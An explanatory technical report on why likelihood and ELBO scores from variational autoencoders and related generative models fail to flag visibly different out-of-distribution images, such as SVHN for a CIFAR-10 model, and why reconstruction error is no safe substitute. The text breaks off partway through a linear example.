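# Out-of-distribution scores for variational autoencoders: why likelihood fails on easy tasks and how the alternatives compare

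## What is a variational autoencoder, and what should an out-of-distribution score do?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples, usually images. After training, it can generate new images that resemble the examples. It can also assign any image an approximate likelihood, which measures how probable the image is under the learned distribution.

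The likelihood might also help detect inputs unlike the training data. A deployed classifier may confidently assign such an input to one of its training categories. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, name medical diagnosis, factory manufacturing and autonomous driving as settings where it is crucial to detect these cases. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution if it comes from the same one. A model that has learned the training distribution well should give OOD inputs a low likelihood, so a cut-off should detect them without labels or examples of OOD inputs. This fails on some pairs of image datasets that a person can tell apart at a glance, and researchers have since proposed several other scores.

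### Latent variables, decoder and encoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which treats each data point as the outcome of two random steps. The first step draws a vector z of latent (unobserved) variables from a simple distribution called the prior, p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. In the second step, a neural network called the decoder turns z into a distribution over images, p(x|z), from which the image x is drawn. The latent vector is normally much smaller than the image. In the VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on small colour photographs, an image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels), while z has 100.

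The decoder's output is a set of parameters for a probability distribution over each pixel value, and the designer has to choose the family. This choice, the decoder distribution, fixes what a mismatch between image and reconstruction costs:

- A Bernoulli distribution needs one number p per pixel and gives the log-probability x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p). It suits pixels that are either black or white. Many people also apply the formula to grey values between 0 and 1, where it no longer defines a proper probability distribution; the continuous Bernoulli supplies the missing normalizing constant.
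- A Gaussian needs a mean and a variance. With the variance held fixed, the log-likelihood is the negative squared error times a constant, plus another constant.
- A categorical distribution gives a separate probability to each of the 256 values that an 8-bit pixel can take. Xiao and colleagues used this one. It can fit any shape of distribution, but has no built-in notion that 127 lies next to 128.

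The decoder usually treats the pixels as independent given z, so log p(x|z) is a sum over pixels. All dependence between distant parts of an image has to pass through the latent variables.

The likelihood of an image is its probability averaged over every latent vector that might have produced it:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

The integral has no closed-form solution because it contains a neural network. One could estimate it by drawing latent vectors from the prior and averaging p(x|z), but in 100 dimensions nearly every draw decodes to something quite unlike x, and the few that contribute much to the average would almost never turn up. Drawing from the posterior p(z|x), the distribution of the latent variables given the image, would work far better, but computing it by Bayes' rule, p(z|x) = p(x, z)/p(x), requires the unknown p(x). Kingma and Welling (2019) point out in *An Introduction to Variational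 Autoencoders* that a tractable likelihood would yield a tractable posterior and vice versa, and that a VAE has neither.

The encoder is a second neural network that takes an image and outputs a distribution q(z|x) meant to approximate the posterior, commonly a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation for each latent coordinate. Older variational methods ran a separate optimization for every data point, whereas a VAE uses one network for all of them, which is called amortized inference. This saves a great deal of computation, but the encoder is fitted only to the training images, so nothing guarantees that q(z|x) is close to the true posterior for other kinds of images.

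### The evidence lower bound

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the average, over samples from q, of log q − log p. The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric, so exchanging q and p generally changes its value.

The likelihood can now be split in two. Since log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over samples from q(z|x) leaves it unchanged. Replace p(x) by p(x, z)/p(z|x), multiply and divide by q(z|x), and the logarithm separates into two averages:

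log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The first term, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, is the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z|x). A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the gap between them is exactly the encoder's error on that input. A rearrangement turns the ELBO into something a computer can evaluate:

ELBO(x) = average of log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

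The reconstruction term is an average over latent vectors from the encoder, and it is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability from those vectors. The KL term penalizes an encoding that strays from the prior. For a Gaussian encoder and the standard Gaussian prior, it has a closed form, half the sum over latent coordinates of μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ², where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information about the image. Moving its mean to 2 adds 2 nats (units of natural logarithm).

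A small example illustrates the identity. Suppose z takes only two values, each with prior probability 1/2, and the decoder gives some image x probability 0.6 under the first value and 0.2 under the second. Then p(x) = 0.4 and log p(x) = −0.916. By Bayes' rule, the true posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If the encoder instead outputs 0.5 and 0.5, the reconstruction term is ½ log 0.6 + ½ log 0.2 = −1.060 and the KL term to the prior is zero, so the ELBO is −1.060. The KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior is 0.144, and adding it to the ELBO gives −0.916, which equals log p(x).

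Training raises the ELBO averaged over the dataset. Each step runs the encoder on a small batch of images, draws a latent vector for each image as z = μ + σε, with ε from a standard Gaussian, and runs the decoder on the result. It then adjusts both networks by gradient ascent. Drawing z this way, called the reparameterization trick, lets the gradient pass through the random step into the encoder. In Kingma and Welling's original experiments, one latent sample per image was enough with batches of 100 images. Raising the ELBO tends to raise the likelihood and shrink the encoder's error.

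A low ELBO score may mean that the image is improbable under the model or that the encoder handles the image badly, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### A tighter estimate

More samples can close part of the gap. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, draw K latent vectors from the encoder, give each the weight w = p(x, z)/q(z|x), and take the logarithm of the average weight:

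L_K(x) = expected value of log[ (w₁ + … + w_K) / K ]

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x) for any encoder that gives some probability to every z that could have produced x. L_K is a lower bound on log p(x) because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. With K = 1 it is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues prove that the bound never loosens as K grows, and that it approaches log p(x) when the weights are bounded. In the example above, a single weight is 0.6 or 0.2 with equal chance. Two samples average 0.6 in a quarter of cases, 0.4 in half and 0.2 in the remaining quarter, so L₂ = −0.988, which halves the gap of 0.144 between the ELBO and log p(x).

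The importance-weighted estimate improves on the ELBO because it tolerates poor samples. The ELBO averages log-weights, so one latent vector that explains the image very badly sharply lowers the average. The importance-weighted estimate needs only some of the K vectors to explain the image well. Burda and colleagues suggest that an encoder that places about 20% of its samples in the right region may still be good enough.

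How large K must be in practice is less clear. Kingma and Welling warn in their 2019 introduction that importance-weighted estimates scale notoriously badly to high-dimensional latent spaces. Burda and colleagues argue that their estimator does not suffer from high variance, because it takes the logarithm of the average weight. Both can be right, because an estimate can be nearly the same on every run and still be well below the true value. The estimate is still used. For example, the outlier detection method in *Memorize Early, Then Query* (2026) uses the negative bound with K = 2 as its loss for each input.

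Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood divided by log 2, to convert nats into bits, and by the number of values in the input. Lower values mean higher likelihood. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 values of every pixel would score 8. The VAE of Xiao and colleagues averages 4.12 on test images of the kind it trained on. The unit makes large differences in likelihood look small. For an image with 3,072 values, a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension is about 307 bits, or a probability ratio of 2³⁰⁷. Comparing figures also requires checking the decoder distribution, because a categorical distribution yields true probabilities, while a Gaussian yields a density, which can exceed 1 and make bits per dimension negative.

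### Relatives of the VAE

Some of the evidence about likelihood scores comes from other model families, and a score that works on one may fail on another.

A hierarchical VAE stacks several layers of latent variables. The prior generates the top layer, each layer generates the one below it, and the lowest generates the image. The encoder has a matching chain of distributions. The ELBO and the importance-weighted estimate both still apply.

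A normalizing flow, such as Glow, is a chain of invertible steps that turns an image into a vector of the same size with a simple known distribution. Its exact log-likelihood is the log-density of that vector plus the log-determinant of the Jacobian matrix, which corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze space around the image. A flow has no bottleneck and no approximate posterior.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the values before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities to get a likelihood, which is also exact. However, it generates images slowly, one value at a time, and needs a fixed order of pixels, which Kingma and Welling consider somewhat awkward for images.

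A diffusion model adds noise to an image in many small steps and trains a network to reverse them. One can view it as a hierarchical VAE whose latent layers are full-size noisy copies of the image and whose encoder is fixed, not learned. Its likelihood, like a VAE's, is normally bounded or estimated numerically.

On test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection described below, Xiao and colleagues measured 4.12 bits per dimension for their VAE, 4.05 for Glow and 3.57 for PixelCNN. Of the three models, the VAE assigns the lowest likelihood to images like those it was trained on, though its likelihood is a lower-bound estimate and the other two are exact.

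### From a number to a decision

An OOD score is a number computed for a single input. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the input. In this report, a higher score means "more likely OOD", so a likelihood enters with a minus sign. The simplest score for a VAE is −ELBO(x), or the negative of the importance-weighted estimate.

Some methods instead test whether a whole batch of inputs comes from the training distribution. Xiao and colleagues include two 2019 methods in this class, a typicality test and a score based on batch normalization, and object that real applications normally have to judge one input at a time. Judging a batch is much easier. The average score of 100 independent inputs has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single score, so two distributions whose individual scores overlap heavily can have clearly separated averages. However, a batch test does not identify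 which inputs are foreign, and if only a few are, the average may hardly change. Good results on batches are therefore not evidence that a method works on single inputs.

Xiao and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the application. A threshold can be set without any OOD data by scoring in-distribution images held out of training and choosing the value that only 5% of them exceed. With 5,000 such images, this is roughly the 250th highest score. About 5% of future in-distribution inputs will then be wrongly flagged as OOD, with a sampling error of around 0.3 percentage points. The images must be held out because an overfitted model gives its training images a higher likelihood than new ones from the same source. Xiao and colleagues saw signs of overfitting in their larger VAEs.

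Such a threshold controls the false alarm rate but doesn't guarantee a detection rate. The number of foreign inputs that exceed it depends on what those inputs are, which nobody knows in advance. When foreign inputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are foreign and the system catches 8 of them at a 5% false alarm rate, it also raises roughly 500 false alarms.

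### Measuring a score

Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged (true positives) against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged (false positives) at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting as half.

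Suppose three in-distribution inputs have scores 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs have scores 3, 5 and 6. The OOD score of 3 is higher than 1 and 2 but lower than 4, while 5 and 6 are higher than all three in-distribution scores. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Chance gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, with OOD inputs tending to score lower than in-distribution ones. Flipping the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.11 into 0.89, but knowing that the flip is needed requires knowing in advance which OOD inputs will appear.

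A score can carry information even if its AUROC is 0.5. If the in-distribution scores are 3 and 4 and the OOD scores are 1, 2, 5 and 6, half of the eight pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD score are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.5. But a rule that flags every score outside the range from 3 to 4 separates the two groups perfectly.

The false positive rate at 80% true positives (FPR80) is based on a single point on the curve. To compute it, we lower the threshold until it flags at least 80% of the OOD inputs, then take the share of in-distribution inputs that it also flags. In the first example, flagging at least 80% of the three OOD inputs means flagging all three, so the threshold has to fall below 3. It then also flags the in-distribution input with score 4, which gives an FPR80 of one third. If a paper counts in-distribution inputs as the positives instead, the same scores can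 give a different FPR80, so comparing it between papers is risky.

Xiao and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. Unlike the AUROC, this area depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, which is also its chance level. Their tests use 5,000 random in-distribution images and 5,000 random OOD images. At that size, an AUROC near chance has a sampling error of about 0.006, so differences in the third decimal place mean little. This error does not include the variation from retraining the model.

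### The easy tasks

A dataset pair consists of a training dataset and a foreign test dataset. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that the model trained on CIFAR-10 and has to flag SVHN images; the reverse pair swaps the two, and its result can be entirely different. A task counts as easy here when a person separates the two datasets at a glance. The same few datasets recur in most papers:

- MNIST: small grey-scale images of handwritten digits.
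- FashionMNIST: grey-scale images of clothes, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- SVHN: colour images of house numbers, cropped from street photographs.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces.
- LSUN: photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and churches.
- Uniform noise: synthetic images in which every pixel value is an independent random draw from 0 to 255.
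- Constant images: synthetic images with one random value per colour channel, repeated over the whole area.

"Easy" here means easy for a person, not necessarily for a model. A person is unlikely to mistake a face from CelebA for a truck from CIFAR-10, yet Xiao and colleagues call CelebA and LSUN hard cases for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. All the scores they tried performed poorly on these two datasets. They attribute this to textures similar to those of CIFAR-10 and to the lack of class labels in training.

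A model receives all images in one format, so Xiao and colleagues resized everything to 32 by 32 pixels. They gave a VAE trained on FashionMNIST only the first channel of each colour image, and gave a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 grey-scale images with the one channel copied three times. An MNIST digit given to a CIFAR-10 model therefore has three identical channels, which colour photographs rarely have, and a score could in principle respond to the identical channels and not to the digit.

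## On which easy tasks do likelihood and ELBO scores fail?

A density model could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, so that a classifier makes no prediction when an input has very low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Bishop on novelty detection, and note that a panel of researchers suggested it again in 2017. They tested it on deep generative models and found pairs of datasets for which a model trained on one assigns higher likelihood to images from the other than to images from its own.

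### The first counterexamples

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports test likelihoods for two Glow normalizing flows, each small enough for a single GPU. Each model was tested on images from its training dataset and from another dataset in the same format. The model trained on FashionMNIST averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on FashionMNIST test images and 1.83 on MNIST digits. The model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN house numbers. Lower values mean higher likelihood, so both models assigned higher likelihood, on average, to the dataset they were not trained on. For the CIFAR-10 model, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 pixel values.

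Overfitting does not explain the result, because even the CIFAR-10 training images averaged 3.39 bits, a full bit worse than SVHN. A few extreme images do not explain it either, because the histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood. Stopping training earlier would not have helped, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Although the CIFAR-10 model does better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, a Glow trained on SVHN does better on SVHN than it does, averaging 2.06 bits.

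Other training datasets gave similar results. A Glow model trained on CelebA assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to faces. A Glow model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes) than to ImageNet. The difference was large for SVHN and modest for the other two.

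Nalisnick and colleagues then repeated the test on the two main dataset pairs with a PixelCNN and with a convolutional VAE that had a categorical decoder. The foreign images again had higher likelihoods in all four cases. Glow and PixelCNN compute their likelihoods exactly, so the VAE's approximate posterior cannot be the only cause. For the VAE, they published histograms but no AUROCs, so their paper does not show how often the VAE scores a foreign image above an in-distribution one.

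### AUROCs for an ordinary VAE

Xiao and colleagues measured this two years later. The table gives their AUROCs for the negative log-likelihood, with one column for each training dataset. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters and NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces, both in the same format as MNIST.

| Foreign test images | VAE trained on CIFAR-10 | VAE trained on FashionMNIST | VAE trained on SVHN |
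|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.201 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.074 | – | 1 |
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 1 | 0.982 |
| KMNIST | – | 0.731 | – |
| NotMNIST | – | 0.943 | – |
| Constant images | 0.258 | 0.928 | 0.213 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | – | – |
| LSUN | 0.494 | – | – |
| Uniform noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst failures are on the pairs that look easiest. The VAE trained on photographs of animals and vehicles nearly always assigns a higher likelihood to a handwritten digit than to a photograph. In the table, the VAE trained on FashionMNIST gets the ranking backwards only for MNIST. It separates clothes from colour photographs almost perfectly and does well on NotMNIST, but its results on KMNIST are mediocre.

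Differences of a few hundredths between such figures mean little, because the table and the ROC curves in the same paper differ by that much. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the table has 0.201 and the ROC curve gives 0.165. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the table has 0.193 and the ROC curve gives 0.161.

A dataset's average likelihood can be a poor predictor of its AUROC. Under the CIFAR-10 VAE, constant images average 2.49 bits per dimension and SVHN images 3.63, against 4.12 for CIFAR-10. The average for constant images is much further from CIFAR-10's than the SVHN average is, yet their AUROC is closer to 0.5. The likelihoods of constant images must vary widely, and since these images differ only in colour, some colours must be far less probable than others.

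Which pairs are reversed also depends on the model family. For models trained on FashionMNIST, constant images average 1.35 bits under Glow, against 3.25 for clothes, so Glow wrongly rates the constant images as more likely. The VAE gets the order right, with 4.21 against 3.20, and so does PixelCNN, with 4.01 against 2.68. All three models reverse CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the gap is 1.40 bits for Glow, 1.18 for PixelCNN and only 0.49 for the VAE.

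Xiao and colleagues report an average of 5.98 bits per dimension for uniform noise under the CIFAR-10 VAE, which cannot be correct as described. Uniform noise over 256 values has an entropy of 8 bits per value, and no probability model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the data. Either the noise was less random than described or the calculation differed in some way. The AUROC of 1 is still plausible, because truly uniform noise would average at least 8 bits, which is even further from the 4.12 of CIFAR-10.

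### Reversed rankings and chance-level rankings

The low AUROCs in the table reflect two different problems. On MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and constant images, the CIFAR-10 VAE's likelihood helps distinguish foreign images from CIFAR-10 images, but it tends to be higher for the foreign ones. On LSUN and CelebA, the ranking is close to random.

A reversed ranking limits the detection rate. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of CIFAR-10 images and a share f of the foreign ones. Every flagged foreign image scores higher than the 95% of CIFAR-10 images below the threshold, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95f. With an AUROC of 0.008, f can be at most 0.8%, so the detector would flag CIFAR-10 photographs at least six times as often as digits. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 8% for FashionMNIST and 20% for SVHN. The actual rates may be much lower.

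An AUROC can differ from 0.5 by about 0.1 even when the test images show the same kind of content as the training images. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) compared training and test images from the same dataset as a control. The likelihood bound gave AUROCs of 0.476 for FashionMNIST, 0.485 for CIFAR-10 and 0.488 for MNIST, but 0.599 for SVHN. Given this variation, the 0.465 for CelebA is no evidence of a reversal, even though it is several sampling errors below 0.5. When Xiao and colleagues trained the VAE with other settings, the CelebA figure varied between 0.462 and 0.528.

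### Does a different VAE help?

Those other settings changed the weight of the KL term. A β-VAE multiplies this term by a number β during training; an ordinary VAE has β = 1. People usually lower β to get better-looking samples, and raise it so that individual latent coordinates capture separate properties of the image. Changing β also changes how much information about the image the latent variables hold, so it might affect the OOD ranking.

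Changing β made almost no difference. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Xiao and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.189, 0.171, 0.194 and 0.153 at β = 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 10, compared with 0.193 for the ordinary VAE. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the four AUROCs were between 0.154 and 0.231. There is no trend in either series, and the AUROC for noise was 1 throughout.

They also varied the number of channels in the networks from a quarter to four times the original number. The AUROC stayed between 0.176 and 0.203 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and between 0.110 and 0.237 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

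A more expressive architecture doesn't solve the problem either. Havtorn and colleagues trained hierarchical VAEs, with three layers of latent variables for grey-scale images. The plain ELBO gave an AUROC of 0.268 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.083 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. According to their appendix, both figures were computed with 1,000 importance samples, so a loose bound is unlikely to explain the low AUROCs.

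In the second result, the model fits CIFAR-10 better than the VAE of Xiao and colleagues, at 3.74 bits per dimension instead of 4.12, but ranks SVHN worse. We can't attribute the drop to the hierarchy alone, since the two models also use different decoder distributions, but the better fit to the training data did not fix the ranking. BIVA, a deeper hierarchical model with ten layers, averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.35 on SVHN, almost exactly the figures that Nalisnick and colleagues had found for Glow.

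Havtorn and colleagues also tested their FashionMNIST model on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They suspected that the mostly white backgrounds made the task artificially easy, so they also tested a version with the grey scale inverted. Inversion lowered the AUROC of the plain ELBO from 0.898 to 0.261. For SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, it lowered the AUROC only from 0.982 to 0.965. A good result on one foreign dataset may therefore depend on a property, such as a white background, that has little to do with what the images show.

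### Swapping the two datasets

None of these failures occurs when the training and test datasets are swapped. Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Havtorn and colleagues measured AUROCs for the plain ELBO of 0.992 on SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 1.000 on MNIST against FashionMNIST. The ordinary VAE in the table above reaches a similar 0.982 on SVHN against CIFAR-10.

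SVHN images get a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images whichever of the two datasets the model was trained on, and the same is true of MNIST images compared with FashionMNIST images. The likelihood score therefore succeeds when the model is trained on SVHN or MNIST and fails when it is trained on the other dataset in the pair. The AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 after training on SVHN does not show that the model has learned to recognize house numbers, because a model trained without any house numbers produces the same order. One possible explanation for the order is that SVHN and MNIST images are simpler.

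For the same reason, testing in only one direction can be very misleading. If a paper reported only how a model trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10, plain likelihood would look like an excellent detector. Yet even a model trained on SVHN fails on constant images, with an AUROC of 0.213.

Likelihood and ELBO scores detect uniform noise most reliably, with an AUROC of 1 for all three VAEs in the table and all the β-VAEs. This helps detect a broken sensor that outputs static, but it is weak evidence that a score works on out-of-distribution images with any structure.

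### Newer results on images

Researchers still find the reversal with recent training methods, at least on flows. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained new Glow models on images as a comparison for their main study. The models' AUROC was 0.072 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the 0.064 they quote from a 2021 paper by Morningstar and colleagues, and 0.990 for the reverse pair. AUROC was also low for CIFAR-100 against SVHN (0.085) and CelebA against SVHN (0.154). For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 it was 0.486, which is again chance level.

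Shrinking the images to 16 by 16 pixels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.359, but the ranking was still reversed because the AUROC was below 0.5. Kim and colleagues also trained RealNVP, an earlier flow, on images compressed by converting each one into statistically independent components and keeping between 30 and 1,024 of them. The AUROC rose from 0.231 to 0.314 as the number of components fell, but never reached 0.5.

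These experiments did not include VAEs, and the VAE AUROCs in this section date from 2020 and 2021. The newer results confirm that the choice of datasets still produces the failure, but they don't show whether a VAE trained with current methods would have the same AUROCs.

### Tabular data

Kim and colleagues mainly study tabular data, in which each input is a row of measurements rather than an image. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly detection tasks, to avoid picking favourable ones. They trained each model on half of the normal rows in a dataset, then used it to score the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies. They computed the likelihood with NICE, a simple normalizing flow, and compared it with 13 other detectors, six classical and seven based on deep learning.

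They argue that a low AUROC alone does not prove that something is wrong with the likelihood, because the anomalies in a dataset may be hard for any method to find. Their definition therefore compares the flow with the other detectors. A "counterintuitive phenomenon" occurs if two conditions hold:

- The share of comparison detectors with a higher AUROC than the flow exceeds a value β (unrelated to the β of a β-VAE).
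- The smallest lead among those better detectors exceeds a value γ.

CIFAR-10 against SVHN meets both conditions, since other detectors reach AUROCs above 0.90 while Glow's is 0.064. For the tabular data, Kim and colleagues tried β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no dataset met the definition at any combination.

The second condition is very hard to satisfy, which weakens that result. If the flow had an AUROC of 0.10, twelve detectors had 0.90 and the last had 0.11, the smallest lead would be 0.01, so this obvious failure would not count. Kim and colleagues partly answer this objection by replacing the smallest lead with the average or the largest one, and again no dataset qualified. No detector led the flow by more than 0.166 on any of the 47 datasets, so the likelihood never failed badly where another method did well.

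The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on one of the 47 datasets, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors were also below 0.5 there, and the best reached only 0.632. The flow was below 0.6 on five datasets. Its mean AUROC over all 47 was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods, and the runner-up's was 0.836. These means are somewhat inflated because Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies.

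The study is good evidence for using a flow's likelihood on ordinary tables. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a small colour image has 3,072 values. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in results between tables and images to this and to weaker correlations between tabular features. They caution that genomic data, with tens of thousands of closely related features, may behave differently. The result also may not extend to a VAE, which has a bottleneck and only an approximate likelihood.

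### Why flipping the sign is no remedy

Flagging the images with the highest likelihood instead of the lowest would correct the reversed ranking of SVHN, but the detector would then miss uniform noise. On the CIFAR-10 VAE of Xiao and colleagues, this change would raise the AUROC from 0.193 to 0.807 for SVHN and from 0.008 to 0.992 for MNIST. For uniform noise, the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0, because noise would be scored as more typical than practically any CIFAR-10 photograph.

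The scores fail because some out-of-distribution images score higher than the training data and others score lower. In bits per dimension, SVHN averages 3.63, CIFAR-10 (the training dataset) 4.12 and noise 5.98 (or at least 8, if the noise is truly uniform), so no single cut-off can separate CIFAR-10 from both SVHN and noise. The VAE trained on SVHN has the same problem with constant images and CIFAR-10. Flipping its score would raise the AUROC for constant images from 0.213 to 0.787 but lower the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.982 to 0.018.

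Someone who chose the score's sign by testing on SVHN would flip it and no longer detect noise. A rule that flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods doesn't require choosing a sign, so it could catch noise at one end and most MNIST digits at the other. It would do less well on SVHN, whose likelihoods overlap more with those of CIFAR-10. For LSUN and CelebA, an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't show how many images fall outside the normal range, and the rule would miss any that fall inside it.

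## Why is reconstruction error not a safe replacement?

Reconstruction error is an alternative to the likelihood that measures only how accurately a model reproduces its input. The encoder compresses the image, the decoder reconstructs it, and a large difference between the original and the copy marks the image as OOD. For a VAE, this score keeps the reconstruction term of the ELBO and drops the KL term.

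### Two reconstruction scores

The simplest score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the decoder's output when the latent vector z is the encoder's mean. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance s², the reconstruction term −log p(x|z) at that z is this error divided by 2s², plus a constant, so both rank images in the same order. With a Bernoulli decoder, the reconstruction term depends on pixel brightness even when x̂ matches x exactly.

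In *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, An and Cho (2015) proposed a score that also uses the spread of the encoder's and decoder's outputs. It draws several latent vectors from the encoder, and for each one the decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every input value. An error counts for less where the decoder predicts a larger variance. For example, an error of 0.2 lowers the log-probability by 2 nats if the decoder's standard deviation is 0.1, but by only 0.125 nats if it is 0.4 (leaving out the normalizing term). The reconstruction probability is the average probability of the original input under these distributions, and a low value marks an anomaly.

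An and Cho describe this score as an estimate of the ELBO's first term, the average of log p(x|z). Their algorithm, however, averages the densities p(x|z) without taking logarithms, which can give a quite different result. If two latent vectors give log-densities of −100 and −120, the average of the logarithms is −110, while the logarithm of the average density is −100.7. The algorithm's average is the importance-weighted estimate without the factor p(z)/q(z|x), so it does not penalize latent vectors that are unlikely under the prior.

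They also argue that a probability makes the threshold more objective, because 1% means the same thing on any data. This argument does not hold for continuous data, because a Gaussian decoder gives a density, whose value depends on the units of measurement.

Both scores depend on the assumption that the bottleneck prevents accurate copies of foreign inputs. The latent vector can hold only a small part of the information in an image, and training should fill it with whatever distinguishes one training image from another. A foreign image varies in other ways, so its copy should be poor. For this reason, squared error remains a standard choice. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for OOD detection in reinforcement learning, includes it as a detector but cautions that expressive autoencoders sometimes reproduce OOD inputs with low error.

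### Accurate copies of foreign images

An and Cho's own results included a clear counterexample three years before Nalisnick and colleagues reported the reversal for likelihoods. They trained VAEs on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the remaining digit as the anomaly. The AUROC was 0.921 when the anomaly was 2 and 0.917 when it was 0, but only 0.596 for 7, 0.545 for 9 and 0.136 for 1. A plain autoencoder did no better on 1, with 0.135. An and Cho attribute the failure on 1 to its shape, a single vertical stroke, which the VAE had learned to reproduce by training on digits such as 4, 7 and 9.

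The opposite experiment, training on 1s, gives nearly perfect results. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained plain autoencoders on one digit at a time. When the training digit was 1, reconstruction error separated 1s from the other digits with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at all ten bottleneck sizes they tried. The two experiments used different models, but 1s tended to have lower errors than other digits whether or not the model had trained on 1s. This resembles the likelihood results on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where SVHN gets higher likelihoods whichever dataset the model was trained on.

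*Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a "complexity bias" in the autoencoders that particle physicists use to look for unusual collision events: more complex inputs tend to have larger reconstruction errors, whether or not they were in the training data.

Narrowing the bottleneck improves detection only up to a point. In Denouden and colleagues' results for autoencoders trained on the digit 2, the AUROC of the reconstruction error rose from 0.652 with 798 latent numbers to 0.738 with 32 and 0.900 with 4, then fell slightly to 0.872 with 2. A wide bottleneck lets more foreign digits through, but one that is too narrow also spoils the copies of the training digit. Choosing the best size by AUROC requires examples of the foreign digits, which a real application may not have.

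VAEs also reproduce images from entirely different datasets. Xiao and colleagues show that their VAE trained on FashionMNIST makes good copies of MNIST digits, and that their VAE trained on CIFAR-10 does the same for SVHN house numbers and several other datasets, even though it compresses images thirtyfold. The evidence is pictures of originals and copies, with no AUROCs for reconstruction error alone. The pictures refute the assumption that the bottleneck prevents a VAE from reconstructing images unlike its training data, but they don't show how often such images have smaller errors than images like the training data.

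Havtorn and colleagues found the same with a hierarchical VAE trained on FashionMNIST, which reconstructed MNIST digits about as well as clothes. They conclude that if the lowest latent layer holds enough detail to reproduce both kinds of image, the reconstruction term is high for both, and the ELBO can separate them only through the KL term. That term is a weak detector in such a model because the largest latent layers, which mostly encode fine detail, dominate it.

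### A linear example

A point can be far from the training data and still have no reconstruction error. Suppose the training data are points in the plane near the origin, and a model with a single latent number keeps only their position along the diagonal direction (1,1)/√2. The encoder computes z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the decoder returns the point z·(1,1)/√2.

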